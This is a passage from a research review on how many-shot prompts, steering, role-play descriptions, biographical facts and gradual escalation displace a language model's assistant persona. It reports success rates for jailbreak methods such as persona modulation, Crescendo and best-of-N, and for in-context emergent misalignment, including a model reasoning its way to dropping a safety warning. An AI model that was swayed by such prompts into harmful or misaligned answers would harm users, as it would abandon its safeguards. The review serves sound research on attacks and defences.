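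Arora and colleagues checked the parameters on artificial data. They trained small transformers on text drawn equally from five random generators, then fitted the law to the networks' behaviour. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the training data, and the fitted efficiency tended to be higher when each example was longer. They don't conclude that language models are Bayesian, because formulas without a Bayesian basis fit about equally well.

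Zhang and colleagues apply a similar two-source account to recent chat models that accept images, with a "safe" and a "harmful" mode. To look for these modes in Qwen3-VL-8B, they grouped its internal activations under different prompts. Two groups fit the activations better than one, three or four, on a score that penalises extra groups. This supports the assumption of two modes, but it doesn't show that the model weights them by Bayes' theorem.

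In both accounts, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so the log-odds rise in a straight line as examples are added. Plotted as a probability, the same rise is an S-shaped curve. Log-odds of −6 correspond to a probability of about 0.25%, 0 to 50%, and +6 to about 99.75%.

Zhang and colleagues' own results don't follow a straight line. Their success rates for text examples give these increases in log-odds:

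| Harmful examples added | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| From 4 to 8 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| From 8 to 12 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The first four examples had at least twice the effect of any later four. Added examples also had less effect on Claude 2.0's responses to deception requests as the prompt grew. Adding 16 examples to the first 16 raised the log-odds by 1.3, while adding 64 to the first 64 raised them by only 0.6.

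Each example could still have a constant effect if, as Zhang and colleagues allow, even the harmful mode produces harmful answers only part of the time. The rate of harmful answers would then level off below 100% even as the evidence kept growing steadily. They also suggest that similar examples partly repeat each other, and subtract a penalty for every pair of harmful examples. A fixed penalty can't hold for large numbers of examples, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so past a certain point each new harmful example would weaken the attack. Claude 2.0's curves show no such reversal up to 205 examples.

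### The belief model and its half-dose

Bigelow and colleagues build the slowdown into the law. Their belief model also covers activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, and *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, so a strongly negative *b* means the behaviour is very unlikely at the start. γ measures how much evidence the examples carry. *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is the effect of one unit of steering. At α = 0 every example counts equally, and as α rises towards 1, later examples count for less.

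Bigelow and colleagues take the power N^(1−α) from the earlier power-law findings. If the NLL of the *n*-th example falls as A/n^α, then the total over N examples is approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). They use this total to discount the evidence, with γ = A/(1−α). The slowdown is therefore an assumption borrowed from other data. (One intermediate formula in their paper has inconsistent signs, but the final model and the half-dose formula agree with each other.)

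At the half-dose the log-odds are zero. Setting the left side to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with no steering, the power 1/(1−α) is 2, so the half-dose is the square of −b. That is 36 shots when *b* is −6 and 144 when *b* is −12. The second behaviour starts out about 400 times less likely than the first (0.0006% instead of 0.25%), but displacing the persona takes only four times as many shots.

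The half-dose is very sensitive to α. With *b* = −6 and γ = 1, it is 6 shots if α is 0, about 13 if α is 0.3, and about 390 if α is 0.7. Small errors in the fitted α can therefore produce large errors in a forecast.

A deeper persona also takes a smaller proportional increase in dose to go from mostly intact to mostly displaced. With *b* = −6, the displaced answer goes from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 shots, a nearly fivefold increase. With *b* = −12, it does so between about 96 and 202 shots, roughly a doubling. An evaluator who tests doses far apart could see almost no displacement at one and almost complete displacement at the next.

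### Combining examples with steering

Steering changes the starting point of the curve. Bigelow and colleagues made their steering directions by subtracting the language model's average activations on one kind of answer from its average activations on the opposite kind. They added a multiple of this difference at the single layer where it had the most effect. According to their mathematical model, each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains.

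For illustration, let *a* = 2 and keep the other values from the first example (*b* = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5):

| Steering strength *m* | Probability with no examples | Half-dose |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.005% | 100 shots |
| −1 | 0.03% | 64 shots |
| 0 | 0.25% | 36 shots |
| +1 | 1.8% | 16 shots |
| +2 | 12% | 4 shots |

Steering towards the character that replaces the assistant shifts the curve to smaller amounts of context, and steering towards the assistant shifts it to larger ones. Steering and context can therefore substitute for each other. Near the boundary between the two personas, a small change in either can switch the model's usual answer, even if the same change would have no visible effect elsewhere on the curve.

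Bigelow and colleagues tested this by adding steering to their personality experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 25 doses and each steering strength, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four parameters *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each trait. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98 on data left out of the fitting, and the predicted half-doses correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. In two other models of similar size, the two correlations were both 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

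These correlations show that the model describes the joint effect of examples and steering well, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data were steering strengths, usually three neighbouring values at a time, and the model had already been fitted to every number of examples at other strengths. It therefore mostly had to fill gaps between known curves. Predicting behaviour at 128 examples from measurements at 10 or fewer would be much harder, but also more useful to a developer. The correlations are also for averages over many prompts, which the model fits better than individual prompts.

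The fitted parameters help to compare traits. Narcissism had a later half-dose than the other four traits and responded less to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker internal signal for narcissism, which would lower both γ and *a*.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering was additive only for strengths between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of moral nihilism. Beyond those ranges, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even with a long prompt full of consistent examples. On another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

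The belief model also assumes only two possibilities, the target character and everything else. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger. If personality traits overlap in the same way, steering against one character could make another more or less likely, and a law with a single log-odds value couldn't represent that.

### How well the data separate the laws

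The laws differ most clearly at very large doses. Under a power law without a floor, every fourfold increase in dose divides the NLL by the same factor. Under the belief model with *b* = −6, going from 36 to 144 shots divides it by about 280, and going from 144 to 576 divides it by more than 160,000. Under Arora and colleagues' law, the NLL levels off at −ln P₊. The straight lines that Anil and colleagues found on personality questions favour the power law on this point. They also pose a problem for the belief model, because its slowdown comes from a power law in the NLL, but the NLL it predicts doesn't follow one.

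The high correlations Bigelow and colleagues report can't settle the question, because they are computed from probabilities. NLLs of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by a factor of 100, but the corresponding probabilities, 99% and 99.99%, look almost the same on a plot of rates.

Arora and colleagues compared their own law, the two power laws and an S-shaped logistic curve with no theory behind it. They tested these on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using two reasoning tests, three malevolent personality traits and a set of harmful requests. They measured error as the typical gap between the predicted and actual probability, divided by the average actual probability, so 0.16 means predictions were typically off by 16% of the average.

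| Law | Average error, all tests | Average error without harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Bayesian law | 0.163 | 0.071 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.070 |

The differences in the first column are small, and Arora and colleagues report that most comparisons between the laws were not statistically significant. The last column, calculated from their detailed results, excludes the harmful requests, and the Bayesian law drops from second place to last. Its whole advantage over the ordinary power law comes from one case, Gemma 7B on harmful requests, where its error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63.

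All four laws fit the harmful requests badly. Errors ranged from 0.19 on Llama 3.1 8B to more than 1.2 on Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. Errors on the personality questions were about 0.11 or less. The laws work best on short answers to personality tests, and their parameters are less reliable when fitted to harmful requests. The measure may partly explain the poor fit. To save the cost of a judge, Arora and colleagues recorded only the probability that a reply would open with a particular compliant phrase, and a model can comply without using that phrase.

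They use the same results to argue that the toy attention model can't have the right mechanism, because it yields a pure power law, while curves that level off at both small and large doses fit real models better. The differences in error are too small to support that conclusion. The toy calculation also applies only when there are many examples, so a curve that flattens near zero shots doesn't contradict it. A stronger objection to the toy model is that its exponent is fixed.

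Forecasting is a harder test than fitting a complete curve. Using small transformers trained on artificial text, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest average error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. It no longer led when the laws were fitted to the first 10% of the curve. Averaging their results across network sizes gives an error of 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law.

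The early lead is probably due in part to having few free parameters. A version of the Bayesian law with more parameters had the largest error when fitted to only the first 5%, at 0.182, although it was among the best at fitting complete curves. A flexible formula can closely match a few early points and still predict the later ones poorly.

Arora and colleagues report no forecasts of this kind for real chat models, where the choice of law can matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator measures log-odds of −6 with no examples and −4 with four. If every example counts equally, each adds 0.5, and the half-dose is 12 shots. If the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, the same two measurements give a half-dose of 36. A third measurement at 16 shots would distinguish the two laws, since the first predicts an 88% probability of the displaced answer there and the second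 predicts 12%.

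## Evoking another persona by description, biographical facts or narrow examples

A many-shot prompt demonstrates the behaviour that the experimenter then tests for. Researchers have also displaced the assistant persona with a description of a character, facts about an unnamed person's life, or bad answers on a single topic, none of which show the tested behaviour. The model has to infer the rest of the persona, and the amount of text used varies greatly.

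### Describing a character

In persona modulation, a prompt describes a character who would do what the assistant refuses to do, and asks the model to play that character. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) measured its effect in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They listed 43 kinds of content that developers' usage policies ban and had GPT-4 write one question for each. GPT-4 then invented five characters who would willingly answer each question, and wrote three prompts for each character. They sampled three answers per prompt, for a total of 1,935 answers from each model. For comparison, they also sampled 20 answers to each question without any character.

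| Model | Harmful-response rate without a character | With a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |

All three models date from 2023, so these rates are now history. (One sentence in the paper swaps the last two results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its table and abstract agree with the figures here.)

The true rates were probably higher, because GPT-4 also judged the answers and missed about a third of the harmful ones when the researchers checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. Of the answers it flagged, 91% were harmful. If the same error rates apply to GPT-4's answers in character, about 59% of them were harmful.

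Claude 2's result looks striking next to its many-shot results, where the half-doses for banned requests ran from about 93 examples to more than 205, but the many-shot test was harder. Anil and colleagues used requests that themselves broke the policies, while some of the questions that Shah and colleagues used were harmless as worded. One asked about the roles of men and women in society, which an assistant can answer harmlessly unless it is playing a character with harmful opinions. The highest rates, averaged over the three models, include 96% for promoting xenophobia, 83% for disinformation campaigns and 81% for promoting sexism.

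The experiment also does not show how the effect varies with the amount of description. Description has no natural unit of measurement, and Shah and colleagues did not compare short descriptions with long ones. They note only that success depends strongly on the choice of character.

### Role-play prompts since 2025

Recent tests of role-play prompts disagree widely, partly because the prompts often do more than assign a character. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave seven small open models 50 prompts that told them to play an unrestricted character. A judge model rated 14.0% of the answers at least partly harmful, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. Without Mistral 7B, those averages fall to 6.0% and 1.3%. Across all seven models, the rate was 53.4% for prompts that put the request in a hypothetical or fictional setting.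 These figures are provisional because Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated their judge against human labels.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found a much stronger effect in three of the same models and in Qwen3 14B. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly, depending on the model and the benchmark, but only 0% to 10.4% with role-play prompts. Each role-play prompt combined a character, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. On every model except Gemma, the plain requests also came with a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which may explain part of the drop.

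A further experiment held the system message constant and tried every combination of character, scenario and closing instructions. Without a character, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the character to both raised it by only 12.4 points. This may understate the character's effect, because compliance was already above 50% and had less room to rise. Still, most of the effect came from describing a situation and a task rather than a person. That could explain why the bare characters in Niloy and Rahaman's test had so little effect and the fictional settings had so much.

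Commercial models also differ in how much a described character reduces their refusals. *PersonaHate* (2026) used such characters to generate data for hate-speech research. They cut refusals from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. A keyword filter counted the refusals, so an answer that declined in the character's own voice may have been counted as compliance. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), a persona prompt that a search algorithm had refined on GPT-4o-mini also cut GPT-4o's refusals by 70% on one benchmark. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

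### Facts about an unnamed person

A description specifies directly who should be speaking. Berczi and colleagues supplied that information one small, countable fact at a time, by filling the prompt with questions and answers about an unnamed speaker's life. Each answer is true, harmless and fits many people, but together they fit only one. The facts came from an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on them.

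Berczi and colleagues measured identity by asking five questions, including the speaker's name and his mother's name, 20 times each for every number of facts tested. Given facts about Hitler, Llama 3.3 70B followed an S-shaped curve. It answered as Hitler about half the time with around six facts and nearly 100% of the time by 15. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off near 90%. Qwen3 Next 80B was less sensitive than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most resistant.

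The models' answers to ethical questions changed as well, although none of the facts concerned ethics or politics. With 32 facts, Llama's answers scored only 20 to 30 out of 100 for alignment with ordinary values, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 70 to 80. (The drop to about 53 mentioned earlier seems to refer to a smaller dose.)

Hitler is unusually well documented. Sturgeon and colleagues applied the same method to 15 other personas on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona and dose, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 25 answers about identity and 25 about outlook.

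| Facts in the prompt | In-character answers about identity (95% interval across personas) | Match with the persona's outlook (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% (± 0.5) | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% (± 7.3) | 4.9 |
| 8 | 15.2% (± 10.7) | 7.2 |
| 10 | 25.1% (± 15.6) | 13.1 |
| 15 | 37.3% (± 18.0) | 25.5 |
| 20 | 46.9% (± 19.0) | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% (± 17.8) | 30.4 |
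| System prompt naming the persona | 100.0% | 59.0 |

The first four facts had almost no effect on identity, and the last 12 added only 3.5 percentage points. These results average famous figures with obscure ones that stayed at zero. Once the famous figures are near their ceiling, the average can't rise much further, so doubling the number of facts again might barely change it.

The five generic types may account for many of the zeros. A typical Victorian spiritualist, for example, has no name or birthplace for a model to infer, however many facts the prompt contains. If all five types still scored zero with 32 facts, the ten real people must have averaged about 76%.

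Results from a study of only well-known personas are consistent with this. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model facts about 44 famous people and fictional characters. With 32 facts, the model adopted the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and of harmless ones 97%. Its alignment score fell from 100 to 11 with the harmful figures but only to 90 with the harmless ones, so adopting another identity does not by itself make the model's answers harmful. The number of facts is hard to compare with the doses used by Sturgeon and colleagues, because these facts could include the person's name. It is also unclear what the 32 facts were, because Gautam and colleagues describe having only 16 per persona.

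The number of facts in a prompt does not always predict the response on its own. Berczi and colleagues mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers in which the speaker says it is an AI. When the final question carried the tag, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time. Without the tag, it stayed closer to the assistant. Moving the tag to the AI answers reversed the pattern. The same prompt can therefore shift the persona strongly for one question and weakly for another, depending on which examples share the question's format.

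### Speaking as a persona and representing its beliefs

A model could answer as Darwin without representing his views as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by using their truth probe to score statements that are false by modern standards, with and without the persona. Darwin would have accepted some of these statements, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected others on similar topics.

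With 32 facts in the prompt, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement that Sturgeon and colleagues report, including true ones. In one of Llama's middle layers, scores fell by 0.50 for falsehoods that the persona would have accepted and by 1.38 for those he would have rejected. They call the difference, 0.88, a protection gap. It exists because scores for the persona's false beliefs fell less than those for other falsehoods, not because they moved towards the true end of the scale.

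To see how much of the gap depended on the persona, the researchers replaced the facts with other material of the same form.

| Content of the prompt | Gap on Llama 3.3 70B | Gap on Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the persona | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Facts drawn from the other 14 personas | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts quoted from Wikipedia | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a model | 0.33 | −2.24 |

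On Llama, a jumble of facts about other people produced three quarters of the gap, and neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced more than a third. Sturgeon and colleagues say in their main text that the controls do not reproduce the effect, which is right for Qwen but too strong for Llama. They measured only probe scores for these controls, so we don't know whether a jumble of biographies would also change the identity a model claims.

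The researchers also tested how firmly the model held the persona's beliefs. They wrote one of the false beliefs into the model's previous reply, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. Even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, Llama defended these beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. Facts and system prompts produced even lower rates. The model often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the character.

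Some kinds of training had a deeper effect. A more thorough character-training procedure raised the rate to 62%. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, which makes a model misaligned on many other topics, led Llama to defend misaligned falsehoods 56% of the time. It also moved the probe scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities 28% of the way from false to true, compared with only 5% for the persona's false beliefs after fine-tuning on in-character answers.

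The probe is an imperfect measure of belief because its scores may partly reflect how plausible or coherent a statement is. The scores only weakly predicted which statements a fine-tuned model would defend (correlation 0.21). But the behavioural test, which doesn't rely on the probe, also suggests that the persona's beliefs are shallow.

Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar split for harmful requests. They measured how the model's activations differ between a harmful request and a matching harmless one. When a role-play prompt overcame a refusal, this difference kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the words of the request but only 9% to 14% where the reply begins, compared with 26% to 30% there when the model still refused. Adding the missing difference back restored refusals. The best settings restored them on every request tested, but those requests were also used to find the settings.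 The model apparently still represents the request as harmful, but this representation influences the reply less.

Even when a model claims to be someone else, it can plainly be playing a part. A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment put 15 facts into a single message, and Llama replied that someone seemed to be piecing together a person's profile. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen the same thing in early tests, where some in-character replies showed awareness of the imitation and others showed none.

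### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues described this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* but could not reproduce it with examples in a prompt. They tried up to 256 examples of insecure code on GPT-4o.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) succeeded with other material, using prompts that contained 16 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In a separate test, they used examples of common falsehoods, such as the claim that London gets much more rain than New York, after removing any that were directly harmful.

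The models then answered open-ended questions from a set of 48. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user asked for nothing harmful. When the examples contained bad advice, the researchers left out questions on the same topic. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values.

| Model | Misaligned answers after 16 examples of bad advice | After 16 common falsehoods |
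|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without examples, the judge called only one answer from all these models misaligned. Afonin and colleagues summarise the rates as 1% to 24%, which leaves out the rates of zero. The larger model in a family often had the higher rate. The judge, GPT-4o, probably undercounted misaligned answers, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers labelled 136 of Gemini's answers. GPT-4o missed 9 of the 26 that one considered misaligned and 11 of the 27 that the other did.

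The researchers varied the number of falsehoods from 2 to 32 on Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models gave misaligned answers more often as the number grew, and Gemini 3 Pro gave some after only two falsehoods. Neither model's rate of misaligned answers reached 50%, so the number of falsehoods needed to reach that rate has not been measured.

The effect of adding more examples is uncertain. With 64 examples of bad advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 4% across the three topics and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 9%, which is no higher than with 16. An October 2025 preprint of the study reported rates of up to 58% with 256 examples, but the published version gives no rates for more than 64.

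Examples of insecure code in the prompt had no effect on any of the four models that Afonin and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the earlier failure on GPT-4o. They suspect this is because the examples are code while the questions call for prose. Qwen3 Max, for example, answered a question about a hangover with part of a web program. The negative result therefore seems specific to code rather than true of in-prompt examples generally.

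Correct answers in the prompt counteract false ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24.2% with 16 false answers in the prompt. Replacing four of them with correct answers cut it to 7.9%, and replacing eight cut it to 1.6%. But Zhang and colleagues found that harmless examples barely offset harmful ones on GPT-5.4.

Afonin and colleagues explain the misalignment as a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt, both of which a model learns in training. To test this, they added an instruction to prioritise one or the other. On Gemini 3 Pro, the instruction to prioritise safety cut the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 1.2%, and the instruction to follow the context raised it to 41.2%. The Grok 4 results fit the explanation less well, since the rate was 7.7% without an instruction and 7.3% with the instruction to follow the context. The test is weak evidence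 for this explanation, because a model told to prioritise safety should give safer answers under almost any explanation.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering. Among 264 of these texts that led to misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then told a novice scuba diver that nothing bad would happen. As with the historical personas, the model's answer differed from what it apparently represented as true.

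On Gemini 3 Pro, examples that repeated conspiracy theories led to misaligned answers 32.6% of the time, while examples of false logic did so only 3.1% of the time. If the model were simply treating the prompt as an exercise in giving wrong answers, without taking on a bad character, both kinds of example should work about equally well. The difference may arise because a believer in conspiracy theories is a recognisable sort of person, unlike someone who denies that all positive numbers are positive. The contrast was weaker on Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, at 7.7% and 4.0%, and Afonin and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the categories are fuzzy.

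### Why some personas take so little text

The amount of context needed depends heavily on how directly the text identifies the character. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, naming the persona in a system prompt evoked it every time, even for personas that 32 facts never evoked. The model could play the obscure characters but couldn't identify them from the facts.

The number of facts might matter in this way because each one narrows the set of people who fit. For example, if a model can recall a million people, all equally likely at the start, and each fact fits one in ten of those who remain, then 100 candidates are left after four facts and one is left after six. A real model doesn't eliminate people one by one, but this kind of narrowing would produce the pattern in the experiments, with almost no effect from the first four facts and a rapid change soon afterwards.

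The amount of context needed also depends on how much the model has learned about the character. Someone who appears often in the training data has a higher prior in the Bayesian formulas, so it takes fewer facts to evoke them. If the model has learned nothing about a person, no number of facts will lead it to the name. Examples about German cities, which had no effect in any quantity tried, don't point to a familiar character. Examples of bad financial advice fall somewhere in between, because they suggest a careless or dishonest speaker but no one in particular. They could also come from a quiz about bad advice.

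Fame and directness don't fully explain how readily a model adopts a persona. GPT-4.1 adopted the Hitler persona less readily than Llama did, but it adopted the Terminator, the killer robot from a film set in 1984, much more readily. After a single example set in that year, GPT-4.1 answered as the killer about 44% of the time, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. Gautam and colleagues' Gemma model identified itself as Attila or Hannibal Lecter in all six identity answers, but as Hitler in only three of six. Developers may have trained these models specifically against impersonating Hitler, though neither study tested this. If so, the training did more to stop Gemma from claiming the name than to change its behaviour, because its alignment score with the Hitler facts was still zero.

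## Gradual escalation over many turns

In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps towards a request the model would normally refuse. The in-context pressure builds during the conversation, whereas an experimenter who fills a prompt with examples, facts or a description writes all of it in advance. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, compare gradual escalation to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

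The model's own replies are part of the context that can displace its persona, because the model reads the whole transcript before each answer. A reply that goes a little further than usual acts much like a shot in a many-shot prompt, as an example of an assistant that discusses such things. A cautious reply adds less pressure than a full one, so the total pressure depends on the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

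### Crescendo

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft called their version Crescendo. They tested it on 50 harmful tasks, using GPT-4 to hold ten conversations per task, each with at most ten rounds, and to judge the replies. They also tried several other methods on the same tasks, including two that put everything in one prompt: a many-shot prompt with about 100 examples, and PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a single request.

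| Method | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any of ten runs | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot prompt | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

In an average run, Crescendo's success rate was 16 to 19 percentage points higher than those of the two single-prompt methods on GPT-4, and 47 to 50 points higher on Gemini Pro. The paper's abstract gives the lead on GPT-4 as 29–61% because it expresses the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate and includes two other multi-turn methods. The many-shot prompt may have been weaker than the original because the researchers had to take their examples from a public dataset.

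This comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the small steps. Crescendo also adapted each message to the model's previous reply. When the model refused, the program deleted the refused message from the conversation and tried another, so the transcript kept only the replies in which the model cooperated.

### What changes inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran automated escalations against the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model and a version with circuit breakers, extra fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The escalations succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers, where single-prompt attacks had succeeded only 3.8% of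 the time on average.

The 54.2% is probably an upper estimate. The researchers planned 200 conversations, 20 for each of ten harmful goals, but their percentages are consistent with 83 successes in 153 conversations. If the other 47 failed, the rate would be 41.5%. They also found that the judge model sometimes disagreed with their own definition of success, so they conducted five escalations by hand for closer study.

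For these five, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read. A probe trained on ordinary single-turn exchanges then classified each token of the reply as harmful or benign. The share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as they restored earlier turns, usually most sharply with the first one. When the model could read the whole conversation, the reply looked more like the benign exchanges than the harmful ones, but it looked much more harmful when they replaced the conversation with a direct request.

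Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each step of the escalation keeps the model's internal representations in a region associated with harmless text, so nothing triggers a refusal. They caution that the probe they used to classify these representations was trained on short exchanges, and may be responding to some other difference between those and long escalations.

They also tested how much the model's replies mattered by preventing the final reply from drawing on the earlier ones. In some conversations this made the final reply look more harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it look benign. In others it changed little, and the effect seemed to come mostly from the user's messages. Presenting the whole conversation as a single message from the user made almost no difference, so the content of the earlier replies seemed to matter more than whether the model had written them.

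A larger study appears to contradict the main result. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google under Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. They looked for directions in the activations that separate harmful conversations from harmless ones on matching topics. The separation became clearer as the conversations went on. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by hiding the harm from the model.

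Both findings can be true because the measurements differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's final reply and compared it with single-turn examples. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got the clearest separation from a direction calculated from the last turns of escalations. A model could carry a signal that distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, even though that signal differs from the one a blunt request produces. This would explain why both studies agree that defences built on single requests work poorly against gradual escalation.

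Husieva and Alvarez also used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for a refusal signal, and found that it aligned only weakly with the harmfulness signal. This resembles the role-play results of Chowdhury and colleagues, in which harmful requests still registered inside the model but had less influence on the reply. However, Husieva and Alvarez's evidence is only correlational. Later messages in an escalation are more explicit, so the clearer separation may reflect the wording rather than the model increasingly detecting where the conversation is heading.

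Merging a conversation into one message barely changed the readings that Bullwinkel and colleagues took, but it generally weakened the separation that Husieva and Alvarez measured.

### More turns or more tries

A long conversation gives a model many chances to produce a harmful answer, so a small chance per turn can become a large one overall. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn, and attributes the gain partly to an erosion of the model's defences. But five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5) without any erosion. Similarly, for the hardened Llama model, twenty independent tries at 3.8% would succeed at least once 54% of the time, and each escalation allowed up to ten turns and ten retries.

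These calculations assume that every request is equally difficult. Real requests vary in difficulty, which lowers the success rate for repeated tries, so the conversation history may have contributed something. The calculations also count every turn as a real attempt, although the early turns of an escalation usually ask for nothing harmful. Still, a success rate for a whole conversation can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of trying again.

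Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured repetition on its own. They sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests, each in a fresh conversation, so no pressure could build up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, and to 78% at least once in 10,000 tries. On most models, the success rate after N tries roughly followed a power law:

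−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

Here *a* is the height of the curve at one try and *b* is its steepness. For text requests, curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The equation has the same form as the many-shot power law, with tries in place of shots, but the persona has hardly changed. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The random alterations had made a harmful answer more likely, but the model would still usually refuse.

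The power law appears only in the average over many requests, because the requests vary in difficulty. For a single request, if each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual requests behave this way in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

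For example, two sets of requests could both have an average success rate of 50% on the first try. Every request in one set has a 50% chance of success, while the chances in the other set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Tries | All requests at 50% | Requests spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 90% |
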